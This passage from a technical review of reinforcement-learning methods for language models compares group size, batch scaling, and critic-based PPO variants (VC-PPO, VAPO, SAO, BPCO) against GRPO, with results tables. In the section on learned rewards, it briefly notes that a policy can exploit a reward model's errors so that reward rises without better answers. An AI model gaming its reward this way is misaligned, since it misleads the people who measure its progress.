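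The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. With small groups, the model learned fastest at first because they allowed more steps, but it stopped improving sooner. On the easy problems, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard problems, the best size was smaller because large groups used many answers on problems the model still couldn't solve. PPO and CISPO showed the same trend.

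On easy problems, training with more answers per prompt mainly raised the share for which all four test answers were correct, while on hard problems it mainly raised the share with at least one correct answer in four. The result on hard problems makes sense because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare correct answer. At a success rate of 3%, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 22% of the time, and a group of 128 does so 98% of the time.

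This explanation does not apply to easy problems, where small groups already contain both right and wrong answers and increasing the group size beyond four hardly improves the baseline. Cheng, Xie and colleagues point instead to interference between problems, which Qu and colleagues also blamed for stalled progress on hard ones. After training with small groups, the success rate on some easy problems had fallen to near zero, while larger groups spread the gains more evenly.

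In ScaleRL, changing the group size between 8 and 32 barely moved the curve, which seems to conflict with these results. But ScaleRL tested a much narrower range and kept the total batch fixed, so larger groups meant fewer prompts per batch. The number of training problems also limits how large a group is useful. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, groups of 512 led to overfitting and groups of 256 did better.

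### When a larger batch saves time

Larger batches keep hardware busier during sampling. To produce each new token, an accelerator reads the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading for many answers at once. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this gain in speed from the effect on learning. If a larger batch generates and processes answers 1.4 times as fast but needs 1.6 times as many answers to reach the same score, training takes longer overall.

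They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and one update per batch, until it scored about 77% on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined. In all but the last row, the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size:

| Answers per update | Answers needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
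| 2,048, learning rate unchanged | 205,000 | 16.9 |

An eightfold increase in batch size cut the time by 29%, but a further doubling made the run slower than the original. Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate was worse still. The figures in the second column are identical partly because testing was infrequent, which could hide moderate differences. PPO behaved similarly. Its learning curves roughly matched for batches of 256 to 2,048 answers and diverged at 4,096. Runs with the same total number of answers per update learned at about the same rate whether the groups had 8 or 16 answers.

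The square-root rule works less well when each batch supplies several updates, as in R1-Zero and DAPO. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and eight updates per batch. Larger batches take fewer but longer steps, and long steps lose some of their benefit where the objective curves. Their model of this effect gives the number of answers needed as

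$$N=N_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B^*}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of answers in the batch and $B^*$ is a critical size that shrinks as the learning rate rises. It was about 9,000 at their lowest rate and 2,000 at their highest. Going from 512 to 4,096 answers should then require 1.4 and 2.4 times as many answers in total, close to the measured 1.40 and 2.34. Even with one update per batch, the larger size needed 23–43% more, so the near-perfect match in the 30-billion-parameter runs may not hold for every model.

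Without clipping, training collapsed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 answers with batches of both 512 and 4,096, even though the larger batch size meant far fewer steps. Clipping delayed the collapse by a factor of about two for the small batch and four for the large one. At higher learning rates, training with the larger batch also finished with better accuracy, because only the small-batch runs got worse late in training. Li, Quan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small batch and switching to a large one before training becomes unstable. This agrees with ScaleRL's finding that training with larger batches improves more slowly but reaches better final performance.

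### What carries over to learned rewards

These studies train models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly maths. The matched comparisons described earlier that used learned reward models are smaller and involve short answers. They found PPO and RLOO about equal when both were well implemented, and they did not fit curves to long runs.

Findings about hardware should transfer best to RLHF. Generating many answers at once saves time regardless of how they are scored, and rounding errors in the final layer do not depend on the reward. RLHF answers are usually shorter, so mismatch has fewer tokens over which to build up, but rounding errors still removed some of the gradient in Hugging Face's RLOO runs, even on short summaries.

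Findings about normalisation transfer less well to learned rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of 16, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.24, so GRPO's division multiplies an advantage by at most about 4. With a learned reward, the standard deviation has no such minimum. If four answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, GRPO gives them the same advantages as answers that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, ranging from −1.34 to 1.34. Differences of 0.01 are probably noise in a reward model, but the division turns them into a full-sized update. ScaleRL's finding that the type of normalisation hardly matters may therefore not hold for RLHF.

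Dynamic sampling and the removal of uniform groups have little use when rewards come from a learned model, because learned scores almost never tie exactly. ScaleRL's rule for dropping easy prompts needs a pass rate, which a learned score does not provide.

The most serious problem is that a scaling curve based on a learned reward could rise smoothly without the answers getting better, as in Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO run. In maths, by contrast, a higher ceiling on held-out problems means more correct answers. With a learned reward, a recipe that climbed faster might only exploit the reward model's errors sooner. Comparing RLHF algorithms over long runs would therefore require a second curve, based on human judgements or another measure that the policy is not trained to maximise.

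## The return of the critic for long tasks

RLOO, GRPO and DAPO learn by comparing answers to the same prompt, which works well when sampling another answer takes little compute. Agents often need much more compute per attempt. For example, a coding agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward from a test suite. A critic makes it possible to learn from one such attempt. In 2025, researchers worked out why PPO's critic failed on long answers and how to repair it. Several studies since then have found that critic-based training matches or outperforms GRPO, mostly at small batch sizes.

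### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. It reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$, the default in most open-source software, but almost as well at $\lambda=1$. PPO had also done better at higher $\lambda$ in the 2024 tests on RLHF.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) reported a more drastic failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths with the usual RLHF settings of $\lambda=0.95$ and a critic initialised from a reward model. Answers soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME fell. The answer checker was unlikely to favour any particular length, so they examined the advantages, which were much higher for early tokens than for late ones.

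This pattern arises because the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. A reward model tends to give low scores to unfinished text, as Huang and colleagues' printout showed, so the copied critic predicts more reward as an answer gets longer, whatever the answer contains. Generalized advantage estimation treats each rise as credit and adds up the rises that follow a token. If the prediction goes up by 0.001 per token, a token with ten rises ahead of it gets 0.008 of undeserved advantage at $\lambda=0.95$, and a token with hundreds ahead gets 0.02. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias toward early tokens made the answers shorter.

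Their remedy is to train the critic before training the policy. They freeze the policy, sample answers from it and train the critic to predict the final rewards. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that 150 steps led to overfitting.

A low $\lambda$ also damages the critic during training, because PPO uses $\lambda$ in the critic's targets as well as in the policy's advantages. The target for a position is

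$$\hat V_t=V(s_t)+\hat A_t.$$

At $\lambda=1$, this is simply the observed final reward. At $\lambda=0.95$, the reward has a weight of only 0.6% at a token 100 positions before the end, and the critic's own predictions supply the rest. A bad critic then learns mostly from its own errors. Yuan and colleagues therefore use separate settings, with $\lambda=1$ for the critic and a lower value for the policy. They call PPO with both repairs VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, it gave these results:

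| Training | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, $\lambda=0.95$ for both | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=0.9$ | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=0.95$ | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=0.99$ | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda=1$ | 29.4% |

They argue that using separate $\lambda$ settings for the policy and the critic adds no bias to the policy gradient. But their derivation removes only the baseline. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's predictions for later tokens remain in the advantage, and errors in them still bias the update. The repairs work by reducing those errors.

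With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. On science questions and programming problems, the two differed by less than a point. GRPO's AIME score is well below the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model, so a weak GRPO run may explain part of the gap.

### PPO without bootstrapping

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained the same base model with $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty. At each step, they sampled 64 answers to each of 128 prompts, then updated the critic 12 times and the policy once. Clipping has no effect with a single policy update, so what they call vanilla PPO is a policy gradient with a critic as its baseline, much like the plain policy gradient in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests. They also initialized the critic from the base model with a random output layer, which avoided the bias of initializing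 it from a reward model.

The model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after about a tenth of the training steps DeepSeek used to reach 47.0%. The scores are effectively equal, since they differ by a third of one AIME problem, but the two models were trained on different problems. The result shows that PPO can train a long-reasoning model without elaborate fixes, but it doesn't show that PPO's critic worked better than a group average would have.

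In Hu and colleagues' own comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, $\lambda=1$ was more stable than 0.95 and ended with a higher reward. This doesn't necessarily contradict the table above, where the policy did best at 0.99, because they didn't test 0.99 and they averaged 8,192 answers in every policy update. Averaging over so many answers removes much of the noise that bootstrapping is meant to reduce.

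### VAPO on DAPO's test

In April 2025, ByteDance tested the repaired critic in the same setting as DAPO, with Qwen2.5-32B and AIME 2024. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 60, against 50 for DAPO. The method keeps critic pretraining and the separate $\lambda$ for the critic. It borrows clip-higher and the token-level loss from DAPO, and samples 16 answers per prompt, as GRPO does. It also adds a small supervised loss on correct answers to give rare successes more influence.

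Its main new idea is to adapt the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the answer:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha\,|y|}.$$

Generalized advantage estimation has a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$ that is 20 tokens, however long the answer is. VAPO instead sets $\lambda$ so that the horizon is a fixed share $\alpha$ of the answer's length. With $\alpha=0.05$, the horizon is 50 tokens in an answer of 1,000 ($\lambda=0.98$) and 500 tokens in an answer of 10,000 ($\lambda=0.998$).

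The developers removed one change at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without clip-higher | 46 |
| VAPO without token-level loss | 53 |
| VAPO without the loss on correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO with one answer per prompt | 55 |
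| Full VAPO | 60 |

VAPO scored below DAPO when any one of its three critic repairs was left out, so on this test a faulty critic was worse than none. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the critic doesn't account for all ten points of that lead. VAPO also uses a supervised loss on correct answers, which DAPO lacks, and without that loss it scored 54, only 2 points above verl's rerun of DAPO. VAPO needed only 60% as many steps to match DAPO's score, though each step includes the extra work of training a critic.

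### Why agents strain group methods

In maths, a team can sample 16 answers to each problem and compare them to tell good from bad. The coding agents discussed below may take 300 turns and 128,000 tokens before the tests produce one reward. GRPO gives every token the agent wrote the same advantage. If the agent finds the right file, writes a correct fix and then breaks it in the last turn, the update discourages the good steps along with the bad one. Other attempts eventually correct this, but each needs its own sandbox and tool calls.

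A group also can't be used for training until its slowest attempt finishes. If one attempt in ten takes far longer than the rest, the chance that a group contains at least one slow attempt is 57% for a group of eight and 81% for a group of 16. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps changing while the finished attempts wait, so they are stale by the time the trainer uses them. Some settings, such as learning from a live user's request, allow only one attempt.

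### SAO: one rollout per prompt

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the group. Its method, SAO, samples each prompt once and sends the trajectory to the trainer as soon as it ends. Without a group to provide a baseline, SAO depends on the critic.

For maths with a Python tool, they first fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on worked examples and used the result to initialise both the policy and the critic. They then pretrained the critic on a large set of trajectories, because they had found that its poor starting point was a major bottleneck. During reinforcement learning, they updated the critic twice per batch of 128 trajectories so that it kept up with the changing policy. They set the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's and froze its attention layers, which had caused most of its unusually large gradients.

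The critic learns from the observed reward, with $\lambda=1$. For the policy, $\lambda$ follows VAPO's length-adaptive formula with $\alpha=1.5$. In a long answer, the final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 51%, in the first token's advantage, compared with two parts in a billion in VAPO, so SAO relies much less on the critic's intermediate predictions. SAO also masks tokens with extreme importance ratios, using a simpler version of IcePop.

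Agents need one more change, because much of a trajectory is text the policy did not write, such as the output of a command. SAO skips this text when it computes advantages:

$$\delta=r+V(\text{start of next action})-V(\text{end of this action}).$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 as the agent finishes a command that runs the tests, and 0.8 once the agent has the output and is about to act again. The last token of the command then gets credit for the 0.3 rise. Skipping the output also keeps thousands of tokens the agent didn't write from shrinking the weight of later rewards. A simpler design with one value per turn scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 after 400 steps, compared with 89.8% for a design with a value at every token.

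These are the main maths results, with the same number of trajectories per batch for every method:

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its row gives the last scores before the collapse. Adding the mask to GRPO raised the average score by 12 points, and replacing groups with single rollouts and a critic raised it by another 4. Most of SAO's lead over plain GRPO therefore comes from the mask, which works with or without a critic. The two masked methods performed about equally for the first 400 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed the critic's benefit.

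On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model solved 23.0% of the tasks, masked GRPO 27.0% and SAO 29.8%. SAO solved only 14 more of the 500 tasks than masked GRPO, which is weak evidence by itself, but the difference is in the same direction as in the maths results.

The critic needed its refinements. With one critic update per batch instead of two, accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. Training all of the critic's parameters lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.3% to 90.6% but hardly changed it on BeyondAIME. VAPO without the mask collapsed at about step 90. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, the alternative that takes the least compute, gave only 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, so single rollouts are not enough without a good baseline.

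Hou and colleagues also simulated learning from users whose tastes change. A judge model rewarded one writing style, which they switched twice during training. SAO recovered faster than a baseline that averaged the 128 most recent rewards, because that average reflected the old preference for a while after each switch.

### GLM-5.2

SAO is also part of the agent training behind GLM-5.2, according to Hou and colleagues, whose two lead authors did the work as interns at the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is an open model with 750 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for each token. If its critic is as large as the policy, the earlier figure of 16 bytes per trained parameter implies that the critic needs about 12 terabytes of memory, less whatever the frozen attention layers save.

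A developer's willingness to accept such a burden suggests that single rollouts were worth it for agents. How much SAO contributed to the finished model is unclear, since the controlled comparisons all used the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Critics that see the solution

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. *Le Critique* calls such a critic a privileged value function. If $z$ is the hidden information, the advantage at $\lambda=1$ is

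$$\hat A_t=R-V(s_t,z).$$

The gradient stays unbiased as long as $z$ does not depend on the choice of token $t$, given the text before it. A reference solution satisfies this condition, but an error message from the program the policy goes on to write does not, because the token may have caused the error. Other answers to the same prompt and their rewards also satisfy it, so RLOO's leave-one-out average is a very simple privileged critic that uses only those rewards.

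The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the policy filled one cell per turn and the critic received the solved grid. An ordinary critic would almost have to solve the puzzle to judge a move, but a critic with the solution only has to compare the move against it. In a task that involved predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the privileged critic received three other answers and their rewards. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than a group average, and the privileged critic did better than both. These results are training rewards averaged over two or three runs, so they show faster learning on the training tasks but not necessarily better performance on new ones.

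Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that giving the critic the reference answer sped up training on a small set of maths problems. But the policy also overfitted sooner, so its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined.

### Further faults in the standard recipe

Qi and colleagues used that small set in a stability test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach almost full reward. Standard PPO collapsed even at $\lambda=1$. They then fixed the training method one part at a time.

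The collapse stopped when Qi and colleagues changed the clipping rule. A limit on the importance ratio restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones, as the DAPO paper had reported. The new rule limits the change in probability itself, so the same limit applies to every token.

At $\lambda=0.99$ the run became unstable again, which exposed faults in the critic. It predicted rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1. They fixed this by passing its raw output $z$ through a bounded function:

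$$V=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z.$$

A raw output of 0 then means a predicted reward of 0.5, and 10 means 0.97. Training the critic on the observed reward, as in VC-PPO, improved stability further. It also corrected a misleading measure of how much variance the critic explained. With a bootstrapped target, that measure was nearly 100% because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier predictions.

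They also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the batch, because the division amplifies noise once the policy solves nearly every problem. Earlier tests on easy problems had suggested this effect. Hu and colleagues used the same division in stable runs, so it isn't always harmful. The risk is probably greatest late in training on a small set of problems.

The finished recipe, BPCO, also uses length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha=0.4$. On about 40,000 maths problems, it outperformed Dr. GRPO when both generated the same total number of answers, with BPCO generating one per prompt and Dr. GRPO generating 16. It also matched or beat the group method with 30-billion-parameter models.

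*EasyPPO* (2026) identifies two more causes of instability. The first is leaving overlong answers out of both the policy's and the critic's training, which changes what the policy optimises. EasyPPO therefore leaves them out of the policy's update but still trains the critic on them. The second is very noisy rewards, which can dominate the critic's gradient. EasyPPO scales the critic's errors to prevent this.

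### Batch size and the direction of the gradient

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size, and such comparisons have given mixed results. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) reviewed several studies that favoured PPO for multi-turn agents and long control tasks. In another study they reviewed, the ranking changed from task to task, and in another, sampling more rollouts in parallel favoured group baselines. They suspected that batch size explained much of the disagreement, and tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

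All methods maximised the same objective, which included IcePop's mask on extreme ratios, but they computed advantages differently. PPO used $\lambda=1$ for the critic and a length-adaptive $\lambda$ for the policy. Increasing $\alpha$ in the length-adaptive $\lambda$ reduces bootstrapping, so varying $\alpha$ changed how much PPO relied on the critic.

Their theory concerns the direction of the gradient, because common optimizers largely ignore its size. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

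$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited samples, and $\nu$ measures its noise. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers $\nu$ but also lowers $c$. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$.

For example, suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=200$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
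|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 3,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

PPO points closer to the true gradient until the batch reaches 3,000 trajectories, and GRPO does so beyond that. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover in general:

$$B^*=\frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q},\qquad q=\left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2.$$

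Longer tasks should move the crossover to larger batches. The gradient from one trajectory is its reward times a sum with one term per action. The products of different terms average to zero, so if each term has a mean square of at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance over $H$ actions is at most $CH$. The noise may therefore grow in proportion to the number of actions, though $CH$ is only an upper limit.

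Wei and colleagues checked the theory on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a typical error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 0.015 in Pendulum, a simpler balancing task. When they lengthened the tasks from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. The batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in Pendulum rose from 4 with 5 actions to 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200.

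### When the critic pays for itself

The language models followed a similar pattern. The table gives average test scores for Qwen2.5-3B on five maths benchmarks and for Qwen3.5-4B on two benchmarks of work in a computer terminal:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
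| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In maths, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and tied with the others. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

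This pattern fits the earlier studies reasonably well. VAPO updated its policy on 512 answers at a time and SAO on 128, and both beat group methods. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 8,192 and roughly matched DeepSeek's GRPO result.

The critic also saved compute at small batch sizes. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and a batch size of 128 did about as well as GRPO with 512, and needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the terminal runs shared. Counting all of that pretraining toward a single run brings PPO to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. But at a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute.

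The evidence is weaker for agents than for maths. The maths results average three training runs, but each terminal setting had only one, so the reported errors there reflect variation between repeated tests, not between training runs. Wei and colleagues used one starting model per task and a fixed number of updates, and they tested their explanation of the crossover against measured gradients only in the control tasks.

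The terminal comparison also doesn't separate the critic's effect from the effect of task variety. At a batch size of 128, GRPO made 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks, while PPO made one attempt at each of 128. Over 200 updates, GRPO could train on at most 1,600 of the roughly 14,000 tasks, while PPO made 25,600 attempts, enough to cover the set almost twice. At a batch size of 2,048, where the methods tied, GRPO also had enough groups to cover the set. Some of PPO's lead may therefore come from more varied training data. This variety is still a benefit of the critic, which makes single attempts practical, but better credit for individual tokens may explain less of the lead than it seems to.

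Hidden information probably did not determine the result of the maths comparison, although all the PPO critics in the language model runs had access to it. A critic given the solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without the solution. But near the start of an answer the two were almost equally accurate, and the trained policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems.

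### The case for keeping groups

Supporters of group methods can accept most of these results and still prefer GRPO. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that methods without a critic match or exceed PPO in practice while using considerably fewer resources. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same reason and also cites the resources needed to tune PPO.

The argument about tuning has weakened in one respect. DeepSeek's example was $\lambda$, and later studies agree on setting it to 1 for the critic and close to 1 for the policy on long answers. But a working critic now needs its own pretraining, learning rate and update schedule, and simplifying any of the parts that SAO's developers tested lowered its score by several points on at least one benchmark. GRPO has none of these settings. A team that can run large batches can reduce the noise by sampling more, and by Wei and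 colleagues' figures it then spends less than it would with a critic.

Some researchers are trying to keep the advantages of both approaches. *SAPO* (2026) accepts that a critic helps to assign credit over long trajectories but objects to the memory it takes, and its method lets the critic share most of the policy's network. TETHER, the other method in *Le Critique*, combines the leave-one-out average $b_i$ with the critic's prediction:

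$$b_{i,t}=(1-\rho)\,b_i+\rho\,V(s_{i,t}).$$

The method chooses $\rho$ to predict the observed rewards as accurately as possible. When the critic is poor, $\rho$ falls towards 0 and the method approaches RLOO. This protects the run, but the method must again sample a group of responses for each prompt and wait for the slowest to finish.

For agents, whether to train a critic depends largely on how much compute each attempt takes. Generating trajectories took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours in the terminal experiments, not counting the sandboxes' own processors. The more compute an attempt takes relative to an update, the easier it is to justify training a second network to learn more from each attempt.
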